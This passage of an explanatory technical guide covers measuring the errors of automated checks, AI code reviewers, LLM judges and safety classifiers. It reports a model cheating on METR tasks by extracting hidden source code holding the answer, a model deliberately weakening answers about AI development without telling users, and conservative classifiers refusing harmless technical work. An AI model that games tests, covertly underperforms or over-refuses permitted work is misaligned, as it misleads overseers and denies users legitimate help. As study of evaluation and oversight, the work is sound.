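In tests with invented cases of overeager behaviour, such as deleting data irreversibly, the reviewing model denied 90.3% of the actions. An attentive user might do better, but a user who has stopped reading approves all of them. OpenAI didn't publish how many such actions real users catch, so it's unclear whether the model catches more than they do.

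### A critic that invents bugs

The trade-off between the two errors applies to reviewers as well. In 2024 McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. The training had three main steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review.
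2. They rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them.
3. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would rate highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the people in the comparison, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per task. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred critiques written by models to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did.

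A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues made this balance adjustable. Their program searches through 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of

$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also include more invented ones. This has much the same effect as moving the threshold on a judge's score. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would be best for training a model, because testing each one would require a separate, expensive training run.

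Contractors also received CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. These teams found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, but still more of both than people who worked without the draft. So the contractors removed some of the false claims but kept others they probably wouldn't have made themselves. They kept or deleted comments more often than they added new ones.

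This looks like deference to the model, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The measure combines invented bugs with trivial complaints, and a contractor may have honestly thought a small complaint was worth keeping.

Another of their experiments is similarly ambiguous. CriticGPT reviewed a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second person found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

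The critic may have picked out worse answers, helped people notice real faults, or led them to accept faults that weren't there. Everyone who rated the answers CriticGPT flagged also saw its critique, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. To measure how far reviewers defer to a model, a developer could have some of them rate flagged answers without seeing the critique, or add deliberately false flags to the queue and count how many of those flags reviewers accept.

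### A reviewer tuned for precision

By late 2025 OpenAI was running a newer reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, to keep developers' trust. They want the expected value of showing a comment to be positive. With $p$ for the probability that the comment is correct, $S$ for the cost it saves if it is, $V$ for the cost of checking it and $F$ for the damage done by a false alarm, that value is

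$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 6 minutes, a correct comment saves 60, and a false alarm does extra harm equivalent to 5 minutes. A comment is then worth showing if its probability $p$ of being correct is above 17%. Check B's flags are above that threshold on average, at 27%. If only 10 in 10,000 outputs are bad, B's precision falls below 2%, and each flag causes an average net loss of about ten minutes. A reviewer that can estimate $p$ for each comment should show only those above the threshold.

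$F$ is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because the main damage may be that people read the next comment less carefully. Trębacz and colleagues don't publish their own values. They let developers adjust the balance through written instructions, which can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. The newer reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs, and in OpenAI's tests this helped GPT-5 both find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

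Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. By Google's definition, the other 47.3% are effective false positives, far more than the 10% Google allows. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google's figure is based only on clicks and its analysers mostly check for simple patterns. Neither figure is a true measure of precision, because an author may follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

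Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. They say that fewer code changes now need a later bug fix, but give no numbers and do not measure how carefully people read code that the reviewer has passed. A reviewer that favors precision makes the risk of false assurance more serious, because it does not flag possible problems when its confidence is low.

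### When a model is fit to review

A model reviewer should make different mistakes from the model it reviews, since an error that both miss will get through. It also has to be capable enough in the subject to recognize errors.

OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they may make the same mistakes. To check for this, Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's comments on code written by Codex and by people. When Codex had written all of a change, 46% of the comments led to a correction, compared with 53% when people had written it. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer is about equally effective on both. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both the writer and the reviewer miss, because those errors produce no comments.

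Another test measured how many known problems the reviewer found when it had less computation. Its recall dropped faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share weaknesses, or because Codex's errors are harder to find.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a separate reviewer helps. One model answers a multiple-choice question and lists three to five claims in support. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it or questions the weakest claim. If it questions a claim, the first model must defend the claim or change its answer, and the exchange can last up to 12 turns. An answer passes if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it. All other answers count as flagged here.

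They tested this on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and the reviewer was either the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet itself, which then answered and reviewed in one reply. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
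|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet itself | 22 of 42 | 52 of 156 | 30% |
| Haiku | 22 of 46 | 24 of 152 | 48% |
| Haiku, required to question at least one claim | 27 of 40 | 42 of 158 | 39% |

Sonnet's instructions also required it to question at least one claim, because without that rule it accepted all its own answers. Although Haiku is the weaker model, it flagged more wrong answers and fewer right ones under the same rule. The differences come to only a few questions, and Haiku reviewed the answers in a separate conversation, which may have helped as much as using a separate model. Even so, a developer who can afford the extra calls has good reason not to let a model review itself in the same reply.

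Flags become less precise when the answering model is stronger, as expected from the base-rate arithmetic. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 187 of the 198 questions correctly. Its reviewer, the small Gemini Flash-Lite, flagged 86 answers, of which only 8 were wrong, mainly because there were so few errors to find. Sedoc and colleagues' figures imply that Flash-Lite flagged 8 of the 11 wrong answers (73%) and 78 of the 187 right ones (42%), although they write that it rejected right and wrong answers at roughly the same rate.

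With GPT-5.5-pro as the reviewer and up to six attempts per question, 10 of the 50 flags were genuine. That is better, but it took about 29 model calls per question instead of four.

The method can fail completely when the reviewer doesn't know the subject. Sedoc and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields.

| Answering model | Reviewer | Accepted answers that were right | Flagged answers that were right |
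|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |

In the weakest pair, the answers Haiku accepted were *less* likely to be right than the ones it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku questioned claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The strongest pair's verdicts still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so not every model reviewer fails on this exam. But 41% of the answers that passed were wrong, which is too many for most uses.

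Calculating either column of percentages requires known answers, so the collapse can't be a warning sign that works without them, as Sedoc and colleagues describe it. Someone who had used Haiku on questions without an answer key would have seen a normal mixture of acceptances and rejections. It is therefore worth testing a reviewer on questions with known answers, from the same field and of the same difficulty, before trusting it on the rest.

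It may also help to tell the reviewer to look for mistakes. In Koren (2026), *Theorist Toolbox*, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. The two models caught three of their own false claims. This is one worked example, and Koren stresses that the remaining mathematics is unverified. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors, since the errors of such models agreed closely in Kohli's tests.

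### Sending doubtful cases further up

If a reviewer reports how confident it is in each verdict, the developer can accept the confident verdicts and send the other cases to a stronger model or a person. Sending a case on like this is called *escalation*.

To set the confidence threshold, the developer compares the model's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of flags that people have already judged. The threshold is the lowest confidence above which the model agrees with people often enough. The sample has to be large enough to establish that rate of agreement. Even if the model agrees with people on all 100 confident verdicts in a sample, its true error rate could be nearly 3%.

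The table shows how this might work for B's 670 flags, with made-up numbers.

| Model's verdict | Genuine flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the flag is false, so dismisses it | 2 | 298 |
| Confident that the flag is genuine, so confirms it | 95 | 5 |
| Unsure, so sends it to a person | 83 | 187 |

People read 270 flags in 27 hours, the same as with the simpler model reviewer. Recall rises from 85.5% to 89% because people no longer spend time on flags that the model can confirm, and the model no longer dismisses flags when its confidence is low. However, five false alarms get through without a person seeing them.

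The gain depends on the model being right more often when it is confident. With Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers would have received the answers more likely to be right, and the worse ones would have passed.

One common measure of a model's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when asked again, but this misses errors that the model repeats every time. Sedoc and colleagues found that a review catches some of these errors. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 GPQA questions, and the stricter Haiku review flagged 8 of them. On 107 questions, all eight answers agreed and the review passed, and 96.3% of those answers were right. A developer could accept only those answers and escalate the other 91 questions.

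### Flags that act before anyone reviews them

A chatbot's user won't wait six minutes for a person to decide whether a request is dangerous. Safety checks on live conversations therefore act on flags without human review, usually by refusing to answer, so every false alarm immediately affects someone.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two versions of such a check. The first version raised the share of harmless requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic had earlier described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second version refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and Anthropic estimates that it requires only about 1% more computation.

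In the second version, a first stage that uses very little computation examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only the exchanges it flags to a stronger classifier. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing. According to a summary by United Nations University, it flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Out of a million harmless exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 flags and 500 refusals, so the second stage would dismiss more than 99% of the flags. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on this version, reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange.

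Most refusals could still be mistaken if harmful requests are rare enough. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system stopped all of them, a million requests would produce 100 justified refusals and about 500 mistaken ones. Anthropic doesn't say how common harmful requests are, so nobody outside the company can calculate the real precision.

An average rate can also hide large differences between users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with checks on biology and offensive cybersecurity, and flagged requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls these checks "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Tech Jacks Solutions reports the company's early estimate that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and adds that the average means little to someone whose kind of work triggers the checks.

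Test results support that objection. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scores 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but only 55.56% if refusals count as failures. The checks must therefore have stopped at least 37% of the questions. These are exam questions in biology, chemistry and physics, so most of the flags were presumably false alarms. Biologists may face a false-alarm rate many times the average.

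When a check flags a harmless request, switching models does less damage than refusing, because the user still gets a reasonable attempt at an answer. On Agents' Last Exam, another test in the same article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the tasks that went to Opus 4.8 had a pass rate of 17.6%, though the two groups of tasks may differ in difficulty.

This works only if users know about the switch. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page safety document. The paragraph revealed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. A hidden flag removes the last chance of review, because a user who doesn't know about it can't object or rephrase the request. It also hides false alarms from anyone trying to count them. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic soon conceded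 that the safeguards were too strict. It promised to notify users when such requests went to Opus 4.8 and to give programmers an explicit reason for each refusal.

Users of the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can also turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and according to Anthropic, the user can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model. The user becomes a kind of reviewer, but can only reword the request, not overrule the check.

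Some flags also cost money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. As of September 2026, it does so only for biology, the development of advanced AI, and attempts to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, which it says are the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. Google's rule for compiler errors is also based on the principle that a flag with harsher consequences needs a lower false-alarm rate. But Google's rule allows no false alarms, while Anthropic gives no rates for the three categories, so its customers can't tell how often they are charged for false alarms.

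## Measuring a check's own errors and correcting the score

Reviewing a check's flags shows its precision but not how many bad outputs it missed. After reading all 670 of check B's flags, reviewers know that 180 are genuine, a precision of 27%. They can't tell whether B missed 20 bad outputs or 2,000, because nobody has read the 9,330 outputs it passed. Recall would be 90% in the first case and 8% in the second.

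Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually give the conclusive test only to people with a positive first result. Running two initial tests helps because we can compare their recall. Suppose we run two checks on the same outputs, and reviewers confirm 90 errors that both checks found, 30 that only the first found and 60 that only the second found. The first found 120 errors and the second 150, so the first has 80% of the second's recall, however many errors both missed.

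If the two checks err independently, we can also use these numbers to estimate how many errors both missed. The first check caught 90 of the 150 errors the second found, so its recall should be about 60%. The 120 errors it found would then be 60% of a total of 200, which leaves 20 that neither check found. But checks often miss the same outputs, as Kohli's judges did, so the real number is probably higher.

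### Reading a sample of the passes

The direct way to find misses is to read a random sample of the passes. If a share $m$ of the passes are bad, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen passes are all fine is $(1-m)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out a value of $m$ if this chance would be below 5%. The borderline is

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad m \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a reader finds no misses in 300 passes, up to about 1% of all the passes could still be bad.

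If 1% of B's passes were bad, that would be 93 bad outputs, and B's recall would be only 66%. To show that recall is at least 85%, a reader would have to check about 880 passes and find no misses. B's actual recall is 90%, but a sample of that size would contain at least one of its 20 misses about six times in seven, and the reader would then need a larger sample.

Once people have read the flagged outputs, the false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate. It is the number of false alarms divided by the number of acceptable outputs. Nearly all outputs are acceptable, so missed bad outputs barely change the rate. B's rate is 5.0% whether it missed 0 or 93 bad outputs.

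These sample sizes assume that readers recognize every bad output. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allowed for readers who miss some. They built AI scanners that search records of AI agents at work for flaws in the test itself, such as a task that lets the agent see the answer. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, a perfect reader would need to find no flaws in 60 records (3/0.05). Mohl and colleagues assumed that people notice 80% of flaws, which raises the number to about 75 records, and that a scanner notices 50%, which raises it to about 120.

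The human reviewers who tested the finished scanners could see what the scanners had reported, which may have led them to agree too often. But people would have struggled to find some of the flaws without help, so hiding the reports would also have caused errors. To address both problems, reviewers could record one verdict before seeing the scanner's report and another afterwards.

### Reading more where errors are likely

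When errors are rare, a random sample contains few of them. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the resulting estimate is right on average but varies a lot from one sample to the next. Readers can find more errors by concentrating on suspicious outputs, such as those that only just passed, but they then have to weight each output by the inverse of its chance of selection.

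*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) shows how much the weights can matter. It measures the errors of a model that identifies police crash reports recording a pregnancy. People read 28 reports that the model had passed over and found that one recorded a pregnancy. Without weights, the model would appear to have missed a pregnancy in 3.6% of the reports it passed over. But the sampling favoured reports like that one, so it represented only about 5 reports, while the other 27 represented about 1,477, which makes the weighted share 0.3%.

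The model raised no false alarms on those 27 reports, but the paper warns that so few cases put only a loose limit on the false-alarm rate. Even in a simple random sample, no false alarms in 27 cases would be compatible with a rate of about 10%.

Forgetting the weights can make a check look much better than it is. If people read 100 of B's flags and 100 of its passes, they will find about 27 genuine flags and, on average, 0.2 misses. Recall from these raw counts is 99%. But each flag in the sample represents 6.7 outputs and each pass represents 93.3, so the weighted totals are 180 genuine flags and 20 misses, and recall is 90%. Accuracy has the same problem, which is why *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) doesn't report it for a judge whose rare verdicts it sampled heavily. Precision needs no weights in this example because it depends only on the flags.

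Some of the sample should still come from outputs that clearly passed. If reviewers read only borderline cases, they won't discover a kind of error that the check passes with high confidence.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

Often nobody reviews the flags, and a report simply gives the share of outputs that a judge flagged. For B this would be 6.7%, more than three times the true share of bad outputs. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and they gave a correction. With $p$, $r$ and $f$ for the base rate, recall and false-alarm rate, as before, and $q$ for the flag rate, the derivation has three steps:

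1. Bad outputs are a share $p$ of the total, and the check flags $r$ of them, which contributes $p\,r$ to the flag rate.
2. Acceptable outputs are a share $1-p$, and the check flags $f$ of them, which contributes $(1-p)f$.
3. The flag rate is therefore $q = p\,r + (1-p)f = f + p(r-f)$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

For B, this is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%, the correct answer.

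When bad outputs are rare, the estimated share of bad outputs is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If B's false-alarm rate is really 6% instead of 5%, the same 6.7% flag rate implies that only about 0.8% of outputs are bad. If it is 7%, the estimate is negative. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an estimate below zero or above one means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Errors in recall matter much less here. If recall is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 2.3%.

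The denominator, recall minus the false-alarm rate, is called $J$, or Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a check that flags acceptable outputs as often as bad ones. B's $J$ is 0.85. $J$ is the same whichever verdict counts as positive, which is convenient because researchers disagree about that.

If $J$ is zero, the flag rate is the same however many outputs are bad, so no formula can recover the true rate of bad outputs from it. If $J$ is close to zero, the formula still gives an estimate but magnifies every error in the flag rate and the false-alarm rate. With a $J$ of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

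### Intervals for a judge's score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language model judges and calculate an interval for the result. They estimate the judge's error rates from a *calibration set*, a group of outputs that both people and the judge have assessed. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

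$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{ok}}}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs the judge assessed in the test, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{ok}}$ are the numbers of bad and acceptable outputs in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this in each direction (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples). The first term shrinks as the judge assesses more outputs, which is cheap. The other two shrink only if people label more outputs.

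Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that passed 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the two kinds of error canceled out.

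They also give an unusually easy example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. The judge passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the judge passed 50% of the answers, the same formula would require almost 900 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

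The people labelling a calibration set could instead label a random sample of the test outputs and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues compared this method with correcting the judge's score on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. Human labels alone were more precise for all seven judges they tried, although the correction came close with Claude Opus 4.6. Under their formula, a judge that makes both kinds of error equally often needs an error rate below about 15% for the correction to be more precise, even when half the answers are wrong. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise.

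### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* combines the human labels with the check's verdicts. People label a random sample of the outputs, calculate how far the check's flag rate on the sample exceeds the sample's true error rate, and subtract that difference from the flag rate on all the outputs. Suppose people label 200 random outputs and find 4 bad ones (2%), while B flags 14 of the same 200 (7%). B's flag rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so the estimated error rate for all 10,000 outputs is 6.7% − 5% = 1.7%.

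A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the check's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = p_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}}).$$

The calculation above uses $\lambda = 1$, while PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. As Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, $\lambda$ falls towards zero as $J$ does. With a useless judge, the estimate therefore relies on the human labels alone, which is much safer than dividing by a number close to zero.

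The table compares five ways of using 200 human labels to estimate what share of B's 10,000 outputs are bad. The margins come from standard formulas and are only approximate, because a random sample of 200 would contain about four bad outputs.

| How people use 200 labels | 95% margin around the true 2% |
|---|---|
| Calibrate on 100 bad and 100 acceptable outputs, then apply Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±5.0 points |
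| Calibrate on 18 bad and 182 acceptable outputs, then apply the same correction | ±3.7 points |
| Label 200 random outputs and ignore B | ±1.9 points |
| Label 200 random outputs and combine them with B's verdicts by PPI++ | ±1.7 points |
| Label 100 flags and 100 passes, and weight them | ±1.0 point |

The second row follows Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels between the two kinds of output. The rule helps, but correcting the score is still less precise than ignoring B, because most of B's flags are false alarms and a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. B is most useful here for choosing which outputs people should read.

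An advantage of the correction over prediction-powered inference is that it can reuse old labels when the base rate has changed. Suppose the labelled sample comes from an earlier set in which 20% of outputs were bad. B would flag 22% of that set, 2 points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 2 points from the new flag rate and give 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's correction still works here if the check's recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed.

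Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives rules of thumb for when a judge's scores are worth adding to human ones. The squared correlation between the two should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. B's squared correlation is about 0.23, which explains why its verdicts reduce the margin only from 1.9 to 1.7 points. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

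*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. A developer who keeps labelling until the score looks good therefore can't rely on the usual confidence interval.

### Comparing models with the same check

If a check has the same recall and false-alarm rate on two models, the difference between their flag rates is $J$ times the true difference. With B, the flag rates of models that give bad outputs 10% and 20% of the time would differ by 8.5 points instead of 10. The raw scores understate the difference but still put the models in the right order. If the check's error rates differ between the models, that order may be wrong.

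Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, show how large that dependence can be. They had 15 models judge one another's answers without an answer key. As mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B's recall fell from 68% on mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 17% on answers from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder questions don't explain the drop, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Nearly all the judges showed the same general pattern, which also appeared in tests of knowledge and of reasoning about text. In their wrong answers, weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

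Suppose that two models each get 40% of a set of questions wrong, and that the judge flags 5% of the right answers from both. If the judge's recall is 68% on the first model's errors and 17% on the second's, it flags about 30% of the first model's answers and about 10% of the second's. A developer who replaced the first model with the second would conclude from these flag rates that errors had fallen by two thirds, although the error rate was still 40%.

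Correcting the second model's score with the judge's error rates on the first model makes this worse, giving an error rate of 7.6% instead of 40%. Using the judge's error rates on the second model gives the right answer, but $J$ is then only 0.12, so small mistakes in those rates change the result a lot. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, and a judge with an answer key may be less affected. Still, a developer who switches to a stronger model should measure the judge's errors again.

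Fiedler found an even worse failure in a real comparison. Mistral Large judged the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
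| Correction, error rates shared between the models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the interval for Gemma's $J$ included zero. Even PPI++, which ranked the two models correctly, gave an interval that missed the true difference.

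The mathematics results show that checking $J$ beforehand isn't always enough. The judge's $J$ was moderate for both models (0.40 and 0.52), and the interval for the difference included zero, so using the same error rates for both seemed defensible. But the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore uses $J$ and its difference between models to detect unreliable comparisons, but not to confirm that a comparison is sound.

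High agreement between a judge and people doesn't solve this either. Researchers often report high agreement and then run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. This is probably because an accurate judge can still have a slight bias, such as toward longer answers, which is easier to detect when there is less random noise.

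### How the scoring rule can decide the result

A score also depends on what the evaluator does with the outputs that a check flags. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

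When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

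| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have completed the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so the interval became very wide.

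The lowest figure also depends on how well METR detects cheating. Under that rule, a missed cheating attempt can count as a success and raise the estimate, while an honest success wrongly flagged as cheating counts as a failure and lowers it.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR was right to publish all three figures, because a reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure and its interval would have thought the result far more certain than it was.

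### What an evaluation report should state

Evaluation reports often leave out this kind of information. Arawjo cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Fiedler and Gupta and Joshi both recommend what to include when a check produces the scores. Their lists, together with the problems described above, suggest that a report should state:

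- which check produced the verdicts, including the model version, the prompt, the method of extracting answers and any threshold
- what counted as a bad output, how the evaluators scored refusals, missing verdicts and cheating, and how much the result changes under other reasonable rules
- the check's recall and false-alarm rate, with intervals, measured on outputs from the model under test
- how many flags and passes people read, how they chose them, and whether they could see the check's verdict
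- whether the score is raw or corrected, by which method, and whether its interval includes the uncertainty in the check's own error rates
- for a comparison, the error rates on each model separately, and the difference in $J$ with an interval.

Gupta and Joshi add that if developers use a check's verdicts to train a model, they should measure the check's errors at both the start and the end of training. Fiedler's last recommendation is to make a weaker claim when these numbers look bad, rather than pick the method with the most favourable result.

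For check B, such a statement could be: "People read all 670 flags and a random 300 of the 9,330 passes, and found 180 genuine flags and no misses. The false-alarm rate is about 5.0%. With 95% confidence, recall is at least 66%, and between 1.8% and 2.7% of the outputs are bad."

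## Using a check to select or train on outputs

A program can sample answers from a model until one passes a check and return only that one, or a developer can train a model by rewarding answers that pass. Both uses favour any answer that passes, including wrong answers that the check fails to catch. ArbitrageForecaster was an early sign of this risk, as its forecasts satisfied the negation rule more often but became less accurate.

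### Sampling until an answer passes

Suppose a check passes 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the model is right half the time, then out of every 100 answers, 45 right ones and 2.5 wrong ones pass, so about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, 4.5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones pass, so about 51% of the accepted answers are wrong.

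Drawing more samples doesn't change this. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90/0.05 = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 18 to 19, whether the answer is the first or the thousandth the program tries.

Misses now matter more than false alarms. Removing all the false alarms would lower the share of wrong answers only from 51% to 49%, but halving the miss rate would lower it to 35%. If the check had no misses, every accepted answer would be right, however many false alarms there were. Raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 90% would then increase the average number of samples the program needs from 22 to 200.

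This arithmetic assumes that the model is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose instead that it always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and the other 50 incorrectly. Its accuracy is still 50%, but if the program keeps sampling, it will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of those other 50 questions.

| Samples allowed per question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right minus wrong |
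|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 4.9 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.3 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 50 | 32.1 | 17.9 |
| No limit | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the program should stop after two samples, even if drawing more takes no compute.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in code. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the check and the extended tests to decide which passing programs were right. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing attempts, more sampling can't bring the weak model up to the strong model's accuracy. Several models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

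They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty between 0 and 8 to each wrong program that passed the check. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, because the risk of accepting a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a right one.

Errors in the extended tests can make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller or larger than it is. Stroebl and colleagues say that if these tests are imperfect, the true gap can only be larger than the measured one. That holds for bugs the tests miss, but the tests also reject some correct programs, as Zhang found for MBPP, and this would make the gap look too large. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would help more than extra samples.

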